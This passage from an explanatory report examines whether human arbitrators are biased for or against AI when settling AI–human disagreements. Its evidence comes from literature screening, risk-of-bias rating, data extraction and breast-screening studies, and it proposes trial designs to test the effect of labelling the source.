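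Borderline cases are common in this work because people interpret the criteria differently. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, researchers corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, and attributed this to disagreement about definitions rather than carelessness. An arbitrator from the same team as the human reviewer may well share that reviewer's definitions, and would then side with the human even without knowing who gave which answer.

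Some studies skip arbitration and treat the human answers as correct. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* compared two AI tools with data that human researchers had already extracted, which it called the gold standard. This method counts an AI's answer as wrong when the AI avoids a human's mistake. A clinical study, *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, settled some disagreements in a better way. When the AI had flagged fractures that the radiologists' reports did not mention, the researchers checked 11 of these cases against CT scans, which depend on neither the AI nor the original report.

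The human reviewer may also be the arbitrator. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* used Elicit, a commercial AI tool, as the second reviewer for 63 of its 130 studies. Two humans who disagreed about a study met to discuss it, but when a human disagreed with Elicit, that human reviewed the discrepancy and normally made the final decision.

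### The European Food Safety Authority's scan

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) regularly searches for new evidence on the risks of gene-edited plants, microorganisms and animals. In its 2026 scan, an AI function in the review software DistillerSR was the second reviewer of titles and abstracts (Ardizzone, Barizzone and colleagues, 2026, *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals*). It had been trained on 4,472 records that EFSA had screened in earlier rounds.

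The human and the AI disagreed on 43 of 650 plant records, and the arbitrator upheld the human in 28 (65%). The arbitrator also upheld the human in 16 of 20 disagreements about microorganisms and 30 of 34 about animals, for a total of 74 of 97 (76%).

An additional EFSA reviewer arbitrated, and the team resolved disagreements through discussion. Ardizzone and colleagues mention no blinding. The arbitrator probably knew which opinion was the AI's, since only the human reviewer could take part in a discussion. The paper also does not mention the AI giving reasons, so only the human reviewer could defend a decision.

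The published totals can be divided by which reviewer wanted to keep the record.

| | Disagreements | Arbitrator kept the record | Arbitrator excluded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human wanted to keep it | 39 | 20 (51%) | 19 (49%) |
| Only the AI wanted to keep it | 58 | 4 (7%) | 54 (93%) |

How often the arbitrator sided with the human therefore depends heavily on which reviewer wanted to keep the record. When the human wanted to keep it, the arbitrator agreed only about half the time. Most of the disagreements the human won were over records that the AI wanted to keep, and excluding those was usually safe because only 122 of the 4,472 earlier records (3%) had qualified.

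The gap between 51% and 7% resembles the gap between radiologists' flags and AI flags in Stockholm, and could likewise reflect either a stricter standard for the AI or weaker suggestions from it. Of the 20 records kept on the human's recommendation, five proved relevant when the team read the full papers. The 54 that only the AI had recommended were dropped before that stage, so nobody knows how many would have qualified. The team could find out by reading those 54 papers, whereas a similar check in Stockholm would mean recalling healthy women for tests.

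Ardizzone and colleagues suggest using the screened records to train the AI for later scans. If those records include the arbitrator's verdicts, the AI will learn from any preference the arbitrator has for the human reviewer, and so will imitate human reviewers, including their mistakes. The AI and the human reviewer would then disagree less often, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the AI.

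An older test of similar software shows why it is only weak evidence of bias when a third reviewer usually sides with the human. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, humans and the AI disagreed on 8% of abstracts, and the second human usually confirmed the first human's decision. But the AI selected only 2% of abstracts, whereas the original review had kept 10%. It missed most of the abstracts the review team wanted, so siding with the human was usually sensible.

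### Ratings of bias in environmental health

Risk-of-bias ratings remain a matter of judgement even after everyone has read the study, whereas screening decisions can be compared with the full paper. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 128 studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Two experienced reviewers had rated eight aspects of each study as low, probably low, probably high or high risk, and had reached a consensus. GPT-5-mini received the same guidance and the passages the reviewers had picked out, but not their ratings or reasons.

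In 85 of 1,007 ratings (8%), either GPT-5-mini or the human consensus chose low or probably low while the other chose high or probably high. A subject expert reassessed these cases, agreeing with the human rating in 40, with GPT-5-mini's in 26, and choosing a rating in between in 19.

This expert arbitrator knew which opinion came from the AI and had access to both sides' reasoning. Three team members first compared the human and AI justifications and described each discrepancy, and the arbitrator worked from those descriptions. Adam and colleagues list the lack of blinding among the study's limitations. The AI also had a disadvantage unrelated to being an AI, because its opinion was compared with one that two people had agreed on.

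The expert's verdicts considerably changed the AI's apparent accuracy. When ratings were compared only by which side of the scale they fell on, the expert agreed with the humans in 47 of the 85 cases and with GPT-5-mini in the other 38.

| Yardstick | Human consensus correct | GPT-5-mini correct |
|---|---|---|
| The human consensus itself | 100%, by definition | 92% |
| The expert's verdict on the 85 disagreements | 96% | 95% |

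The second row assumes that the two sides were right wherever they agreed, which shrinks the gap from eight percentage points to one. Even that one point could be due to the expert's leanings. Neither score shows much skill, because the humans placed 982 of the 1,007 ratings on the low side, and an AI that always answered "low" would have matched them 98% of the time.

The expert does not seem to have simply favoured one source. The expert sided with the humans in all six disagreements about blinding, because GPT-5-mini had marked studies down even when blinding could hardly have affected the outcome. On confounding (other differences between the people being compared), the expert's rating fell on GPT-5-mini's side of the scale in nine of 14 cases. But a preference could still have decided the close calls. About 40% of the conflicts arose because GPT-5-mini treated missing information as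 a risk, whereas the humans gave the study the benefit of the doubt. Both approaches are defensible, and an expert used to the humans' approach might consider it the correct one.

Seeing the AI's reasons could also bias an arbitrator in its favour. Adam and colleagues warn that a model's justification may not reflect how the model reached its rating, so a persuasive explanation can accompany a poor judgement. Over five runs, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating every time in only 62% of cases and stayed on the same side of the scale in 90%, so some of the 85 disagreements might not have occurred on another run.

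### Arbitrators who did not know the source

People who label data for testing AI systems face a similar problem, and some have hidden the source of each label. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used 640 examples in which human annotators had marked whether a text was consistent with its source document. A group of language models labelled the same examples and disagreed with the original labels on about 182. Two experts judged the disputed examples without seeing either label, and their verdict became the new standard. The published error rates imply that the models were right in 84 of the 182 disagreements (46%). When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right over two-thirds of the time.

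*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exercise with everything visible to the two arbitrators. They saw the original human label, a written reason from each of two models (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and any phrase that either model flagged as unsupported. In 84 cases the two models agreed with each other but not with the human label, and the final verdict matched the models' label in 70 of them (83%).

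| | Did the arbitrator know the source? | Whose reasons did the arbitrator have? | Decided for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardizzone and colleagues | Probably | Possibly the human's | 23 of 97 (24%) |
| Adam and colleagues | Yes | Both sides' | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Atasoy and colleagues | Yes | Only the AIs' | 70 of 84 (83%) |
| Nahum and colleagues | No | Neither side's | 84 of 182 (46%) |

The AI's best and worst results both came from studies where arbitrators probably or certainly knew which opinion was the AI's, so knowing this does not consistently help or hurt the AI. None of these studies hid the source from some arbitrators and revealed it to others. Comparing results across the studies cannot isolate the effect of blinding, because the tasks, the AI systems and the quality of the human opinions all differed.

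Part of the 83% comes from the rules that Atasoy and colleagues chose. If the two arbitrators could not agree, a majority vote decided the answer, counting their two labels, the two models' labels and the original human label. When both models opposed the human label, one arbitrator's vote was therefore enough to overturn it.

Here too, the arbitrators agreed with the models more often when they flagged a problem, siding with them in 43 of 44 cases when both flagged an unsupported claim and in 27 of 40 when both found none. As with the marks on mammograms, it is easier to check something the AI has pointed out than to check its all-clear. This also explains why the arbitrators, who knew that both models were AIs, treated them so differently when the models disagreed. They sided with Gemini, which usually objected to a claim, in 26 of the 35 cases in which it was alone in its view, and with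 GPT-5 Mini, which usually found no problem, in four of 22.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest blinded comparison in systematic reviews. In six ongoing reviews, one team extracted data by hand while another used Anthropic's Claude, with a human checking its work. Arbitrators who did not know which team had used the AI compared 9,341 items. The AI-assisted team was right on 91.0% and the human-only team on 89.0%. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* found a much larger lead for the AI system otto-SR, at 93.1% against 79.7%. Its standard was also based on blinded adjudication.

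AI did better in these studies than in the EFSA scan or the PFAS ratings, but blinding may not be the reason. An arbitrator can usually check an extracted number against the original paper, so a preference for the human or the AI is less likely to affect the decision.

In *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024), the arbitrators could decide that Team A, Team B, both or neither was wrong. Neither was wrong if, for example, the instructions were vague and one team had recorded results for everyone assigned to a treatment while the other had recorded results only for those who followed it. The two teams disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates of 9.0% and 11.0% add up to only 20.0%, so the arbitrators must have counted neither team as wrong in at least 12% of the disagreements. If they had been forced to pick a winner, a preference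 for one side could have distorted the scores in those cases.

Hiding the source of an answer takes more than removing a name. *Peerify* (2026) had a human settle disagreements between two AI models about claims made in peer reviews, with the models' names concealed and the order of their answers shuffled. The human chose GPT-5-mini's answer about 49% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 41%, and a third answer in the rest. If one of the two labellers were human, the writing style could still reveal the source. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan for a study of 100 clinical trials, has a team member delete remarks that could reveal the source, such as a note that the mean age was unavailable and the median was given instead. The arbitrator will then read each disputed trial and supply an answer, which becomes the standard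 for both teams. The arbitrator will not check answers on which the teams agree, so mistakes that the AI and the humans share will go unnoticed.

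## Whether to hide the source, and other ways to run arbitration

A review team can fairly easily remove the source from an extracted number. Hiding the source of an opinion on a mammogram is harder, because the opinion comes with boxes, sketches and comments that reveal who or what produced it, and some of that material helps the arbitrator. There are also several other ways to limit bias.

### Four procedures

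The simplest procedure is full disclosure. The arbitrator opens a discordant case, sees which opinion is the AI's, looks at the images and decides. This loses no information, and an arbitrator who knows that a system often marks harmless calcifications can allow for it. Disclosure can therefore keep an arbitrator from treating two unequal opinions as equal, but it does not stop the arbitrator from adjusting too much. The best evidence for disclosure is the Strasbourg experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, in which second readers were right more often when they knew the source. All of them had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors, so the experiment did not test disclosure without a briefing, which might work less well.

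A service could hide the source by having software redraw both opinions in one format, show them in random order and reveal the source only after the arbitrator had decided. This could prevent arbitrators from deferring to the AI or discounting it. It would also stop them from favouring senior colleagues, if the format left out the human reader's name. But the arbitrator would lose the reader's comments and any sense of how reliable each opinion was. In Nottingham, cases flagged only by the human reader carried a much higher risk than cases flagged only by the AI, and an arbitrator who didn't know the source would have only the images to tell them apart. The blinded trials of heart and brain ultrasound suggest that hiding the source is feasible, but in Strasbourg it made decisions worse.

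A service could recover much of this information by turning each opinion into a probability. AI systems already produce scores, and the Dutch radiologists were able to rate their suspicion during ordinary work. The service would use past records to calculate how often a given score from each source had meant cancer when the other reader disagreed. The arbitrator would then see that percentage beside the mark instead of a name. The main legitimate reason to consider the source is that it helps predict the woman's risk, and the percentage would preserve that information. This method would need thousands of past disagreements with known outcomes, and nobody seems to have tried it in arbitration.

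In the third procedure, the arbitrator judges the images first, records a decision or a suspicion score, and only then sees the two opinions. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one encounters. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, researchers argue that reading first should in theory also reduce automation bias, though it takes extra time. But reading first did little to protect the Milan radiologists from bad AI advice. And if a service arbitrates only disagreements, the first look is not fully independent, because the arbitrator already knows that exactly one reader flagged the woman.

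Reading first might even favour the human opinion. An arbitrator with the same training as the first reader will often see the same things, and will then have to change a recorded decision to accept the AI's flag. The procedure would still make bias easier to study, because the recorded scores would show how much each opinion changed the arbitrator's assessment.

In the last procedure, the arbitrator is told which opinion came from the AI, briefed on the AI's typical errors and local accuracy, and later given feedback on outcomes. This addresses mistaken beliefs about the AI rather than a deliberate double standard. The most useful figure would be how often women have cancer when the AI flags them and the human reader does not, preferably broken down by type of finding. Overall sensitivity is less helpful because it includes the obvious cancers that both readers catch. The briefing would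 also need regular updates. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI's performance.

Readers in the London study said that training might help them understand when to trust the AI, and Warren and colleagues suggest feedback on outcomes, but they did not test either. Feedback matters most for the cancers that arbitrators miss, but these may take years to appear. Feedback limited to recalls would show arbitrators their false alarms but not their missed cancers. A service would also have to follow up the AI flags that arbitrators dismissed and report whether the AI had marked the right place.

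### Changing which flags reach the arbitrator

Services can also reduce weak AI flags. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter operating point for the extra review of cases that only the AI had flagged. It would have cut flags from 1,345 to 896 and recalls from 55 to 45, while still finding ten of the 11 cancers. The reviewers had dismissed over half of the original flags after looking at earlier images, so an AI that could compare images over time might spare them much of that work.

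Warren and colleagues mention the more drastic option of recalling women automatically when the AI is very confident. This would prevent arbitrators from discounting those flags, but it would also prevent anyone from catching the false alarms. At the stricter operating point that Ng and colleagues examined in Hungary, 731 flags led to 21 cancer diagnoses. Recalling all of those women would have meant about 35 recalls for each cancer found, so automatic recall would need a much higher score threshold or a different group of women. Two radiologists had already cleared the women in Hungary, so those flags were weaker evidence than an AI flag after a single human reading.

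### Why the source is hard to hide

In a discordant case, one opinion is a flag and the other is an all-clear, so an arbitrator who recognises the source of the flag also knows the source of the all-clear. The marks are one clue. In London, Google's system placed up to ten boxes on one woman's images, more than a radiologist would be likely to draw. Software could standardise the shape of the marks, as the Strasbourg researchers did with their uniform boxes. It could also limit their number, but that might remove the box around the cancer.

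Human notes create the opposite problem. In London they were on paper, which made blinding impossible, and some did not include the location of the finding. A service would have to ask every radiologist to mark findings on screen with the same tool. It could replace free-text comments with a menu of finding types, but a remark such as "larger than last time" would still reveal the human reader if the AI did not use earlier images.

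Arbitrators can also recognise the AI from its typical mistakes, such as a box around a coarse calcium deposit or a lump that has looked the same for years. Knowing the source may be most useful in these cases, so removing them from the concealed group would make concealment look better than it is.

In a consensus discussion, a panel member who read the case earlier will recognise their own opinion. In extra reviews like those in Aberdeen and Hungary, only the AI could have raised the flag, so reviewers can infer the source. A service could hide it by mixing in cleared cases that an additional radiologist had flagged, but finding those cases would take up reading time that the AI was supposed to save.

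### Liability for overruling an AI

Accountability is another argument for disclosure, because arbitrators may have to justify their decisions later. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and manufacturer to share it. But a service can record the source of every opinion without showing it to the arbitrator before the decision.

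That record may affect arbitrators. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the journal NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some learned that an AI had found the abnormality, and others that the AI had also missed it. Some also learned the AI's error rate. The percentages come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

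| What the jurors were told | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the abnormality. Hearing about the AI's false alarms removed this extra blame for the brain bleed. For the lung cancer, the blame fell by an amount small enough to be chance, with only about 136 people in each group. In the screening services described earlier, around 99% of the flags that only the AI raised did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. A lawyer defending an arbitrator could therefore quote a much higher error rate than the 50% in the experiment, though nobody has tested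 how jurors would respond.

Fear of a lawsuit would encourage an arbitrator to recall more of the women the AI flagged, since a patient is more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary recall. The effect on the recall threshold could be modest. Suppose an arbitrator with a 5% threshold cares about missed cancers only because a jury might find against them. If the AI's flag makes such a verdict 20–30% more likely, as in the experiment, the threshold falls to about 4%. It would fall further if a recorded AI flag also made patients more likely to sue.

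The experiment compared overruling an AI with working without one, but an arbitrator has to overrule either an AI or a colleague. Jurors might be just as harsh on an arbitrator who ignored a colleague's correct flag. An arbitrator who dismisses an AI's flag can also point out that another radiologist had cleared the woman, which the radiologist in the experiment could not do. So it is unclear whether liability would lead arbitrators to favour the AI's opinion over a colleague's. If it does, it would counteract the apparent bias against the AI in Stockholm.

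Reading the images before seeing the AI's result may give radiologists some legal protection, even if it does not make them more accurate. In a later experiment by the same group, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions.

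Physicians, like jurors, can judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked German physicians, who often advise courts as experts, to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. When the doctor had given a nonstandard dose, the physicians rated the decision about 6.1 out of 7 for reasonableness if an AI had recommended it, and 5.3 if the doctor had rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. US laypeople gave 5.2 and 4.7, but German laypeople rated the two almost equally (4.8 and 4.7). However, a chemotherapy dose has an accepted standard, while trained readers may reasonably differ on a discordant mammogram.

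The amount of detail in the record could also matter. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality. A stored AI box may have marked that abnormality before the arbitrator decided. If the record contains only "AI flagged, arbitrator overruled", even a box in the wrong place would look like an ignored warning. It would be fairer to keep the box locations and the arbitrator's reason for overruling the AI. Deleting the AI's opinion would remove the legal risk it creates, but it would also remove the evidence needed to check for bias.

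### What EDITH and the Mia trial can add

EDITH, the British trial mentioned earlier, will compare ordinary double reading with two uses of AI among about 660,000 women. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the trial started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial will randomly assign clinic days to the three groups, and each centre will use one randomly chosen AI system.

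In one AI group, the AI acts as the second reader. In the other, it sorts the mammograms before anyone reads them. One expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer, two read those with a high likelihood, and those with a very high score always go to arbitration. The experts in this second group can see the AI's decision, so their opinions are not independent of it. An arbitrator who agrees with two of them may be agreeing with opinions that the AI influenced.

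The University of Warwick's *EDITH* says that "standard human arbitration" will settle the final decisions. The published plans do not specify what arbitrators will be told when the AI is the second reader. English arbitrators normally see both readers' opinions, so they will probably know which is the AI's. According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, experts may see AI results alongside two human readings for a short period when each centre joins. This should familiarise them with the AI, but it will not show them which dismissed flags were cancers.

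EDITH measures cancer detection and recall as its main outcomes, and arbitration rates and reader behaviour as secondary ones. It will also follow women for interval cancers and cancers at the next screen. If its AI systems and arbitrators behave like those in London, the 220,000 women in the second-reader group would include roughly 450 with cancer whom arbitrators sent home despite an AI flag, and about 115 whom they sent home despite a flag from only the human reader. Researchers could use these cases to see which kinds of correct flag arbitrators dismiss. Because different centres use different systems, they could also check whether arbitrators give more weight to the more accurate ones. But EDITH cannot isolate the effect of knowing the source, because it has no group in which the source is hidden.

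A smaller trial in Leeds randomised whether arbitrators saw an AI's opinion at all. It used Mia, made by Kheiron, which also developed the AI in the Hungarian service. ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023) describes a plan for about 6,876 screens and 1,320 arbitrations. Two radiologists would read every mammogram without seeing Mia's opinion. In one half of the trial, arbitrators would see Mia's opinion as well as the two human ones, and a flag from Mia alone would send a case to arbitration. In the other half, Mia would analyse the images only afterwards, so arbitrators would see just the human opinions.

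The main outcome is how much more often arbitrators agree with Mia when they can see its opinion. The fairest comparison would leave out the cases that only Mia flagged, since these reach an arbitrator in just one half of the trial. Even then, the trial tests the effect of an additional opinion rather than the effect of knowing that it came from an AI, and arbitrators might have shifted just as much towards a third radiologist's opinion. Whether greater agreement with Mia would be good or bad depends on how often Mia was right, and at ordinary screening rates the whole trial would include only about 60 cancers. Enrolment was due to end in February 2024 and publication was planned for August 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

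### A trial that would isolate the label

The clearest test would use old mammograms with known outcomes, because researchers could change the source labels without affecting anyone's care. They would choose cases on which an AI and a radiologist had disagreed, and balance the set so that both were right equally often. They would tell the arbitrators this, so that neither source's record would be a reason to trust it more than the other.

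Software would show both opinions in the same format. In a random third of the readings, it would label the flag "AI" and the all-clear "radiologist", whatever their true source. In another third it would swap the labels, and in the rest it would show none. The arbitrators would agree beforehand to take part in a study where some labels might be false. Each would score the images before seeing the opinions, score them again afterwards and then make a decision.

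Comparing the two labels would show whether the same flag led to recall less often when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The unlabelled readings would help show whether arbitrators were hard on the AI or lenient towards colleagues. To check whether the labels were believable, researchers would ask some arbitrators to guess the source of unlabelled opinions, preferably before making their decisions. Researchers could also brief half of the arbitrators on each source's typical errors to see whether this reduced any bias.

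Such a study need not be much larger than the one in London. Suppose nine pairs of arbitrators each read the same 1,000 cases, 100 of them cancers, with every case appearing three times under each labelling. That makes 9,000 arbitrations, with 300 decisions about women with cancer under each labelling. As a rough estimate, the study could detect a difference of about ten percentage points in how often arbitrators recalled women with cancer, and three or four points for healthy women. It could easily miss a smaller bias. The arbitrators would also know that their decisions had no consequences.

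A live trial would avoid that last problem, but it could not use false labels. It could only hide the true source in a random half of the discordant cases, which would test whether disclosure helps patients. The trial would have to be very large. If 1% of cases flagged only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis when arbitrators could see the source, detecting a rise to 1.5% when they could not would take about 15,500 such cases. At the Stockholm rate, EDITH's entire second-reader group would produce about 7,500.
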